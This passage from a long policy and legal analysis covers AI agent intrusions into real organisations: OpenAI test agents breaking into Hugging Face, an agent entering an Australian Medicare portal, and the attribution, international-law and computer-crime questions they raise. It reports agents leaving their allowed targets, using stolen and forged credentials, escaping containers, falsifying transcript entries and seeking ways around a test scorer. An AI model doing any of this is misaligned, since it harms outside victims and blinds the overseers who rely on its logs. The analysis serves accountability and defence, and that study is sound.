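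None of the three matching items would have been enough alone. Two different thieves can steal the same password. The account belonged to someone who had done nothing. An outsider who saw the host name could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was another victim whose machine the attacker was using as a relay, because the agents had taken over that server too. Together, the three items made a strong case, which OpenAI's records of its own test runs then confirmed.

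Hugging Face could not tell from its traces of the attack who had run the agents, and OpenAI, which had run them, did not know what they had done. Connecting the attack to OpenAI's agents required both sets of logs and a company willing to say what it had found. It also required some luck, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came from a different episode, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that weekend, the discovery might have taken much longer.

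Cameron points out that a company that has been attacked may have to notify clients, insurers and regulators before it knows whether it is dealing with criminals, a state or a laboratory running a test, even though some of these duties depend on which it is.

Hugging Face's picture of its attacker was incomplete even after the match. While trying to stop the intrusion, it had recovered some of the agents' logs from the application at Modal. It matched these with its own records and sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the reconstruction. The result still describes "the agent", in the singular, although METR later counted about 700 agents. Hundreds of agents that share tools and passwords can look like one attacker to the victim. The number matters for blame because a single misbehaving agent may be an anomaly, while hundreds point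 to a cause in their training or situation.

### Which system, whose system, and on whose orders

"OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face" combines three findings. An investigator has to establish which model and software carried out the intrusion, who was running them, and whether someone ordered the attack, someone hijacked the agent, or the agent acted on its own. Each finding needs different evidence, and the investigator can't reliably infer one from another.

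The model's name does not identify the deployer. The agents that misbehaved at AISI used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI, a British government institute, was running them. A high degree of autonomy also does not show that nobody gave an order. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack around thirty organisations. The agents did 80 to 90% of the work. A victim's log might have looked much like Hugging Face's, but Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state.

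A victim's logs can show that an agent was at work and sometimes which machines it came from. To find the deployer, investigators usually need help from whoever hosts the model or rents out the machines. The deployer nearly always holds the evidence of whether anybody ordered the attack. Investigators need the agent's exact instructions and everything else it read while working, because a hijacker's instructions could have arrived in a web page or a message. They also need a record of its reasoning and actions in order, and an account of how the developer trained and configured the model. In a human operation, intelligence agencies may intercept the calls in which somebody gives the order, but an intrusion that nobody ordered has no such calls, and the nearest equivalent is the agent's transcript.

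METR had most of this for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had instructions to use one particular flaw. METR understands that the research model was neither a "helpful-only" model, which a developer trains to comply with any request, nor one built specifically to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. METR also took 100 random messages from the message board, searched its transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents it studied had written nearly all the messages. METR did this to find out how complete its data were, but the result also makes it unlikely that an outsider was posting orders.

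The deployer also has the most to lose. A deployer who did order an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident, and could produce harmless instructions afterwards. METR worked at OpenAI's invitation with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword search. It saw no sign of redaction, but had to rely on OpenAI's word that there was none. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so METR could not question it or check whether it would behave the same way again.

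The conclusion that nobody ordered this attack is well supported. OpenAI volunteered an embarrassing account, and it would be very hard to forge so many long transcripts that also matched the victim's logs. A small company with one agent and one short transcript would find it harder to convince anyone.

### Identifiers, logs, detection and notice

Several proposals would make agents easier to trace. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend agent identifiers, beginning with critical infrastructure such as power and water. Each agent would carry a lasting credential that the organisations it contacts could verify cryptographically, allowing them to recognise and record the agent. This would help most when an agent intrudes by mistake. The Claude models that mistook real companies for part of a simulation might have presented their identifiers, and the companies could then have called the deployer.

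An agent trying to break in can avoid using its own identifier. OpenAI's agents used strangers' accounts and forged administrator credentials when their own permissions were insufficient. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. The registry would show who is responsible for a law-abiding company's agent, but not whether anybody had ordered a particular act. A credential that follows an agent between organisations also creates a record of what its user does, which is why Mittelsteadt and colleagues call for investment in technology that protects privacy.

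Better logs would help establish what orders an agent was given, provided that the agent cannot rewrite them. At OpenAI, some agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that runs their commands. The transcript would then record one command while a different one ran. In one of the falsified entries that METR found, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts can be right only if those logs are different from the transcripts METR received.

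The transcripts showed the preparations for these falsifications, but an agent that wanted to mislead an investigator might hide its preparations. Agents could also have altered the messages on the message board, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems the board ran on. METR thinks this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

The remedy is to have a separate system, outside the agent's reach, record each action as it happens, and to compare its log with other companies' records. Hugging Face's logs were valuable because OpenAI's agents could not have rewritten them from inside a test environment at OpenAI. The log should also identify the individual agent, because a record of the login that OpenAI's agents shared could not show which of them had used it. None of this helps if a deployer keeps no logs or refuses to hand them over.

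Companies that provide models can look for attacks in their own traffic, as Anthropic did in September 2025. They can see both the instructions and the actions, so they are well placed to tell whether someone ordered an attack or the agent began it on its own initiative. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that attackers already spread their work over several providers, citing a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities that combined Claude with OpenAI's models. Each provider could therefore have seen only part of the attack. No provider can see what a person does with an open-weight model on private machines. Closer monitoring also means that providers examine more of what innocent customers do.

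The same report proposes a standard format for alerts about agents and an international exchange through which model providers and cloud companies would share signals. Such an exchange could have shortened the search in July. If Hugging Face had been able to circulate the suspicious host name and account on 13 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server that day, though somebody would still have had to check. OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, even though it was both provider and deployer and had full access to its agents' reasoning. It now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity.

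The remaining proposal is to require deployers to tell victims. Notification now depends largely on the deployer's judgement, and Google decided that its model's three intrusions were not worth disclosing. A legal duty would reduce this discretion, but the penalties would have to be set so that deployers were still better off disclosing an intrusion than hiding it. The duty would not help when a deployer stays anonymous or has not discovered the intrusion. Anthropic, for example, discovered its six only when it searched its old test records. The law would therefore also need to require deployers to keep records and review them.

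## Governments: state responsibility, retaliation and deterrence

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Australia found out 84 days later, when the company sent an email. A government that discovers a foreign intruder usually wants to know how it can lawfully respond, which state sent the intruder and how to deter the next one. Lawyers and strategists developed their answers to these questions with spies, soldiers and criminals in mind, rather than AI agents.

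### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. It found that the service's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password.

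The agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a news site's digest of press reports, the agent reached four government systems, but much less is known about the other three.

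OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during the review of old runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September the team emailed a public Services Australia address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

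Australia directed its public complaints at OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the case in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Albanese expected an inquiry to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and in October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers. The company admitted that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

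On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. It is still unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over it.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), judged OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but also criticised the government. The government's procedures worked well for malicious activity but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider its implications beyond the technical repair. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's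 staff treated the incident as one for several days.

### When an intrusion is a state's own act

Legal analysis usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

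Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, from the army to a local council, counts as the state's own. Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the people involved were acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, so does private conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran did this after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The government endorsed the occupation and kept the hostages, and the International Court of Justice treated the occupation as Iran's act from the time of that endorsement.

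The test for control is demanding. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped, and whose targets it had helped select. The Court held that even this involvement was not enough to make the abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred. An international criminal tribunal later proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the Court kept its own test for questions of state responsibility.

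The Medicare intrusion falls far short of both standards. OpenAI is a private company, and nobody has suggested that an American official told it to research Australian medical spending. The Pentagon has an agreement to use OpenAI's models on classified systems, but a supply contract gives the government no control over the company's test runs. The United States also would not adopt the intrusion merely by declining to prosecute. It would have to do something closer to what Iran did, such as claiming the operation as its own.

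The result would have been different if the agent had belonged to the UK AI Security Institute, whose agents acted against real people and organisations in July. The institute is part of a British government department, so its conduct is attributed to the United Kingdom. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The articles contain no general requirement of intent, so whether an accident can breach international law depends on the particular obligation. The United Kingdom might still have avoided responsibility, because states disagree about whether it is unlawful to enter another state's computers without damaging anything.

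Companies working for governments fall between these two cases. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a 2026 presidential memorandum that sets up a programme for American firms to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control and oversight. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. Suppose a firm's agent leaves the targeted group's server and gets into a foreign hospital's systems. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state has effective control of the operation, the conduct remains attributable to it even when the party ignores a particular instruction. Close supervision is the sensible way to run such a programme, but it therefore makes it harder for the government to deny responsibility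 for what the agent does.

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) are more pessimistic about the law. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, they argue that existing frameworks assume human-controlled actors whose intent and direction can be traced to a state. This is too strong for a state's own organs, because the law presumes that the state directs them and their intent usually doesn't matter, but it fairly describes the difficulty with private firms. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, and say much of the difficulty lies in proving what happened.

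### What a state owes its neighbours

A state may also be at fault for what it failed to stop. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court said every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call this duty due diligence.

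States disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, concludes that it applies there, and states including France, Germany and the Netherlands agree. The United States, Britain and Israel have said that they do not see enough state practice to establish a binding rule. A United Nations expert group adopted a similar expectation in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm.

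For those who accept the duty, it is a duty of conduct. A state that learns of a harmful operation on its territory must do what is feasible to end it, but does not breach the duty merely because its measures fail. The Tallinn experts limited the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. Most thought it also applies where the state should have known of the operation, though they rejected a general obligation to monitor networks. The duty does not depend on the intruder's motive, so it suits an unmotivated intrusion better than any other part of the law of state responsibility. If American officials learned that a company's agent was inside a foreign ministry's network, they would have to get the company to shut it down, whatever the agent was trying to do.

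Even so, the duty would have done little for Australia. The harm probably fell below the threshold, and the intrusion was long over when OpenAI itself discovered it. The flaw in the server remained, however, and anyone else could have used it until Services Australia dealt with it in September. As with Albania's mines, there was still a danger to warn about. But the United States may never learn the facts that would trigger the duty unless it requires its AI companies to report such incidents to it.

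### Force and mistaken retaliation

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states and preserves a right of self-defence against an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. Reading files on a statistics server is neither a use of force nor an armed attack. An agent that disabled a power grid and caused deaths might meet the test for an armed attack, and it would then matter whether such an attack has to be intended.

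Most of the Tallinn experts concluded that only an operation's scale and effects determine whether it is an armed attack, even when a spying operation unexpectedly wrecks another state's critical infrastructure. The International Court of Justice's approach is less clear. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), which concerned American strikes on Iranian installations, it gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had aimed a missile or laid a mine specifically to hit American ships. Even on the majority's view, a victim may use force only where it is necessary, and the experts expected this to be a serious hurdle when the damage was unintended. Force is plainly unnecessary if the company running the agent would turn it off on request.

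Below that level, a victim state has two main options. It can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or excluding a company from public contracts. Or it can take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts, such as disrupting a server in the other state, that the law excuses as a response to that state's own wrongdoing. Countermeasures must be proportionate, stay short of force and aim to make the other state comply with its obligations. If the intruder was a private company's agent and the company's home state breached no duty, the law would not excuse countermeasures, because no state has done wrong.

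Under the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may itself be responsible if the assessment is wrong. The Court was equally strict about self-defence in *Oil Platforms*, where it treated necessity as an objective test that leaves the state no discretion. If no state sponsored the agent, a government that retaliated against a presumed sponsor would therefore be the only state to have clearly broken international law.

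Governments have come close to such mistakes before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. The FBI traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them.

An agent makes the error easier to make. If Australia had noticed the June intrusion itself, it would have seen somebody probe one health agency, fail, get into another, list its files, test whether it could write to the server and leave. An intelligence service preparing a later operation might do the same. The speed of an attack doesn't show who is responsible either. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that its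 speed and nature pointed to the use of AI tools. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack. In either case, a hostile state, a criminal gang or a careless company could have been behind it.

Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the other state to stop, give notice of its intent and offer to negotiate. The delay is useful because it gives the other government time to find out that the attack came from one of its companies. But the articles allow urgent countermeasures without the notice or the offer, and a government facing an attack at machine speed is likely to think its case urgent. The American memorandum also favors action. According to Just Security, it presumes that a foreign criminal group is a legitimate target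 unless the intelligence agencies show that the group is connected to a government. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or to reach the threshold of force. It would still be prudent to check first whether the "group" is a laboratory that has lost control of a test.

### What can deter an agent that nobody sent

Deterrence means persuading someone that they would lose more than they gain from an act. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye set out four means of deterrence: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Punishment threatens harm afterwards, while denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Entanglement refers to ties between the two sides that cause a successful attack to hurt the attacker as well. Norms deter by damaging the reputation of anyone who breaks them. Nye stressed that success depends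 on whom one is trying to deter. When an AI agent carries out an intrusion that nobody intended, that could be the agent or the people who run it.

A state can do little to deter an AI agent by threatening to punish it. The agent has no assets to freeze or officers to indict, and it probably does not know that a foreign government might object. In July, the prospect of failing their test led OpenAI's agents to look for ways around the scorer, and a more severe threat might just have produced more evasion.

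Norms work somewhat better, because developers can train a model to follow them. But the few agents that held back at Hugging Face were exceptions, so norms are not a reliable safeguard. The threat of reputational damage deters only the company, which has customers and regulators to worry about.

Entanglement can deter the company too. An agent loses nothing if relations with Australia sour, while OpenAI could lose a market and a favourable site for data centres. The PM&C reviewers recommended that Australia encourage AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in the country "to maximise leverage" over them, which would make entanglement a deliberate policy. But a government may hesitate to punish a company whose investment it has courted and whose models its agencies use.

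Denial works even when the defender doesn't know what the intruder wants. A server that doesn't run strangers' commands is as safe from a research agent as from a spy. Much of this is defence rather than deterrence, because a persistent agent may keep trying where a human would give up, but it will still fail if the defence holds. In a small example from the Medicare case, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept its non-public data out of the agent's reach on the same morning that Services Australia did not.

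The example also shows the weakness of denial, because the agent moved on to the next agency. A well-defended office can divert an intruder to a worse-defended one, and Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that hospitals, municipalities and small utilities have the least money and staff to defend themselves. The PM&C reviewers therefore recommended that the whole government retire old technology, limit the number of systems that face the internet and move data into secure central environments.

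Agents also make deterrence by denial harder. One patch can stop every copy of a conventional worm because the worm behaves the same way on every machine, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that agents can adapt at each step. They put more weight on detection, citing research that even modest improvements in it could sharply reduce an attacker's chances. They propose decoy systems that attract agents and record their behaviour, and AI tools that sort the growing number of alerts. Decoys are well suited to an intruder with no hostile motive, provided they look useful to an agent trying to finish a task. Some evidence suggests that active defence works. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the model completed a 32-step simulated intrusion but struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Developers have since released stronger models,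 so defenders can't count on newer agents struggling in the same way.

Punishment regains much of its deterrent effect when a government directs it at the operator. OpenAI did not choose to enter the Medicare portal, so a threat to punish hacking could not have deterred it. But it did choose what its agents could reach, how closely to watch them and when to tell the victim, and a government can attach a penalty to each of those choices. For about 55 of the 84 days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed the intrusion, and for at least 29 it knew and did not tell Australia. A duty to monitor would be needed to address the first period, and a rule requiring prompt notification would have applied directly to the second.

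Australia's plans follow this logic. The proposed standards would require every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country to maintain security controls throughout development and report incidents rapidly. The reviewers also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

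Penalties have two drawbacks. They can discourage disclosure, so the reviewers suggested protections for developers who come forward, modelled on Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use information about cyber incidents. Their reach is also limited. Australia can threaten to exclude OpenAI from its market, but it has no such leverage over an unknown person abroad running a downloaded model. The company's home government has stronger tools. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention a 2026 American export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers.

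### Carnegie's proposals for Europe

Csernatoni and Pawlak published their paper on 6 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They argue that the EU regulates AI and cybersecurity mainly by checking products before they reach the market, although an agent's behaviour changes with its tools and surroundings. They want rules for agents in operation that require continuous monitoring, limits on what agents may do, logs, reports of autonomous failures and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. The EU's cybersecurity agency would coordinate the reporting with national response teams. High-risk deployments would need political approval and a documented risk assessment.

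They also recommend "asymmetric resilience". Europe would invest in AI-driven defence, spare capacity and rapid recovery so that disruption achieves less, rather than try to match American or Chinese offensive power. In Nye's terms this is denial, and it is the proposal that applies most easily to intruders without a motive.

The operating rules carry over less well. Csernatoni and Pawlak think that Europe places too much weight on developers and too little on the organisations that deploy agents. In the Medicare and Hugging Face cases the developer was the deployer, and the agents were in internal training or tests. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could therefore argue that an agent with access to live websites falls outside the exemption. Even so, a rule written for office assistants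 might not cover a laboratory in California. Csernatoni and Pawlak's plan to cut hostile actors off from computing, hosting and payment services has a similar gap, because a company testing its own model is a legitimate customer of all three until its agent misbehaves.

Internationally, they urge the EU to press for red lines against autonomous operations on hospitals, other critical civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems, and concede that this push needs credible deterrence behind it. Such red lines restrain governments that are choosing targets, but no one at OpenAI chose the health agency's server that its agent ended up in. The agent was there because the server held the data it was looking for. To cover such a case, states would have to promise to make companies on their territory keep agents under test away from other people's systems, and tell the victim quickly when they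 fail to do so.

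## Computer-crime law and the people behind the agent

If no state is behind a break-in, ordinary criminal law applies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much of what the CFAA forbids, but the Act applies to people and organisations, and most of its offences depend on what the defendant intended.

At a Senate hearing that autumn, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm argued for blaming the company. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his suggestion that anyone reading the long accounts of the OpenAI incident should replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Ohm said the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Both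 can be right, because Ohm's substitution assumes a person who meant to get into somebody else's computer, and a prosecutor has no such person.

### What each offence requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 U.S.C. § 1030) covers any "protected computer", which includes computers used in interstate or foreign commerce, even outside the United States. In practice, almost any machine on the internet qualifies. The offences most relevant to an agent's break-in apply their mental-state requirements to different parts of the conduct.

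| Offence | Mental state for the access | What else the prosecutor must prove | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional | The access produced information | 1 year; 5 years if the motive was gain, the access furthered another crime or a tort, or the information was worth over $5,000 |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing, with intent to defraud | The access furthered the fraud and obtained something of value | 5 years |
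| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional damage | 10 years if the harm is serious, and more for serious injury or death |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless damage | 5 years if the harm is serious |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | Damage and loss, with no mental state for either | 1 year |

Serious harm includes losses of at least $5,000 in a year, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more computers. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Copying a file is not obviously damage, but OpenAI's agents also made malicious changes to Hugging Face's code, and those changes probably are.

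The fraud offence fits an unmotivated intrusion worst, because no person planned to cheat anybody. The harmful-code offence fits better in one respect, because a person can commit it without entering the victim's computer, for example by emailing a virus. But the sender must intend the damage, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic did. The other three offences each require intentional access without authorisation, although the information offence also covers people who exceed their permission to use a computer.

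The original information offence required only knowing access. Congress changed the requirement to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee responsible explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions, not mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones. Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, adds that a prosecutor must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised.

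### Recklessness about the wrong thing

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think the reckless-damage offence could nevertheless apply. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point out that OpenAI gave highly capable models the task of exploiting software flaws, deliberately disabled their safeguards and left them a restricted connection to the outside world. A prosecutor could describe this as reckless disregard of a known risk. That description is plausible, because a company that measures how well its models attack computers almost certainly knows that they might attack the wrong one.

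But recklessness is enough only for the damage; the defendant must first have intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Someone who lets a large dog roam, knowing that it may get into a neighbour's greenhouse and break the glass, may be reckless about the damage but has not intentionally entered the greenhouse. OpenAI had told its agents to attack only one target, inside the test environment. That instruction is strong evidence that OpenAI did not intend them to enter Hugging Face's systems, even if OpenAI was careless about enforcing it.

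The damage-and-loss offence doesn't solve the problem, because it still requires intentional access even though it requires no mental state regarding the damage. Attempt and conspiracy charges don't help either, because both require a person who meant the offence to happen.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and the names of those who approved the decision. They argue that a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It can also help the prosecution, which must prove that somebody saw the risk, because the risk assessment may be that proof. The document protects a company only if the precautions it describes were reasonable and the staff took them.

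They also see a possible route for victims, because the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator. A claim based on financial loss requires at least $5,000 in losses, and investigating a large intrusion can easily cost more than that. But the victim must prove a violation, including the intentional access. The Act also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim whose complaint is carelessness will usually need tort law.

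### Programs that went further than their authors meant

The best-known precedent is *United States v. Morris*. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and had tried to limit the copying, but he misjudged how fast the worm would spread. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. It held that the word "intentionally" in the version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act then in force applied to the access and not to the damage.

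Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. The case shows that a person can intentionally access a computer through a program without choosing that particular machine. Not having chosen the target would therefore be no defence for someone who sent out an agent to break into whatever it could find. But Morris had designed the worm to get into computers where he had no account, by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws.

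OpenAI also built its test around breaking in, as a prosecutor might point out. But the machine its agents were supposed to attack was inside its own test environment, so OpenAI could authorise the attack, and intending that attack is different from intending an unauthorised break-in.

Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 decision by a federal trial court in Georgia. Porsche had sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car, and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. The ruling came at an early stage, when a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true. More importantly, Porsche chose to send the update. The case would be a useful precedent against a deployer who deliberately directed an agent to a stranger's server and expected no harm, but it is much less useful when the deployer never meant the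 agent to go there.

### Deliberate ignorance and innocent agents

Alston & Bird suggest wilful blindness as another way to prove a guilty mind. Courts have long held that a defendant can't escape a knowledge requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. The firm cites *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court case in which a manufacturer copied a rival's patented deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so recklessness and negligence are not enough.

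A deployer who strongly suspected that its agents were using stolen passwords, and turned off the logs to avoid finding out, would meet the test for wilful blindness. The known facts about OpenAI fit that test less well, because the staff who responded to the alert of 27 June looked at what the agents were doing but seem to have misjudged its importance. Even if wilful blindness could show that a deployer knew the access was unauthorised, the court would still have to find that the deployer intended the access.

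Federal law also covers people who commit crimes through others. Under 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would have been a crime had they done it directly. The intermediary may be innocent. For example, a fraudster who gives false figures to an honest bookkeeper can be guilty of the false tax return that the bookkeeper files. Lawyers call the bookkeeper an innocent agent, a much older use of "agent" than the one in computing.

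This rule answers one objection to prosecuting people for what software does, because the AI agent needs no guilty mind of its own. The wording refers to an "act", so a prosecutor can argue that the intermediary need not be human. But the person who causes the act must do so wilfully, and courts generally also require that person to have the mental state for the underlying crime. Innocent agency therefore makes it easier to convict someone who orders an AI agent to break in, but it does not make anyone guilty when no one gave such an order.

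The prosecution has a much stronger case if the deployer finds out about a break-in and lets the agent continue. Suppose a manager learns on Tuesday that an agent is inside another company's server and leaves it running until Thursday because the data is useful. He knows the access is unauthorised and can end it. The defence would argue that failing to stop a program isn't accessing a computer, but the manager is still supplying the machines the agent runs on, and a jury could infer that he now wanted the access. OpenAI says it did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so the public evidence does not support such a charge in that case.

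### Ordered, loosely instructed and unforeseen intrusions

Alston & Bird sort the possible cases by how far the user directed the agent. The easiest case is a user who tells the agent to hack somebody. The user intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised, and the agent is the user's tool even if it chooses its own route into the server.

In the second scenario, the user gives a broad or vague instruction and the agent breaks in to carry it out. Alston & Bird expect courts to consider whether the break-in was a sufficiently foreseeable result of the instruction, and whether deploying the agent in that way amounted to knowing participation. The first standard resembles negligence, because a reasonable person might foresee a result that the user did not. The CFAA requires more than negligence. The man whose agent removed another customer from a gym waiting list did not, as far as we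 know, want it to do that. If he had seen what the agent did and sent it to do the same thing again, a prosecutor would have much better evidence of intent.

If the agent in the gym example worked through the man's own account, it probably exceeded its authorisation rather than entering without any. The information offence covers both kinds of access, but the reckless-damage offence covers only access without authorisation. The one offence that mentions recklessness therefore might not cover a deployer whose agent alters records through a legitimate login.

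Anthropic's test runs also involved loose instructions, but the gap in the evidence is different. Anthropic wanted its models to break into something, so a prosecutor could at least argue that it intended them to access whatever computer they found. But Anthropic did not know that the models could reach real companies, so it did not know the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI has a more direct defence, because its agents disobeyed a limit on where they could go.

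The hardest case to prosecute is an intrusion that neither the developer nor the operator anticipated. The Act may prohibit that kind of access, but no person has the required intent. Alston & Bird add that the analysis could change if an operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls, failed to respond to repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour or knowingly given the agent excessive permissions.

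Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, goes further. He told Johnson that only the organisation where this first happened could say it didn't know an agent might act that way, and that later intrusions are at least knowing. This is convincing as a claim about awareness of risk, because after July 2026 no developer could credibly say that the possibility had never occurred to it. But under the Model Penal Code, a developer acts knowingly only if it is practically certain that its agent will break in. If it knows only that the agent might, and goes ahead without good reason, it is reckless.

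The number of test runs makes that distinction harder to maintain. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 runs. If every run carried the same independent risk, a company that repeated all of them without fixing anything would have a more than 99% chance of at least one more intrusion. Although that looks like practical certainty, courts are usually reluctant to treat a prediction about many events as knowledge of a particular one. For example, a firm that puts up hundreds of tall buildings can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die, but prosecutors do not normally charge it with knowingly killing that worker. Courts might be less reluctant if an AI company had failed to take a simple precaution.

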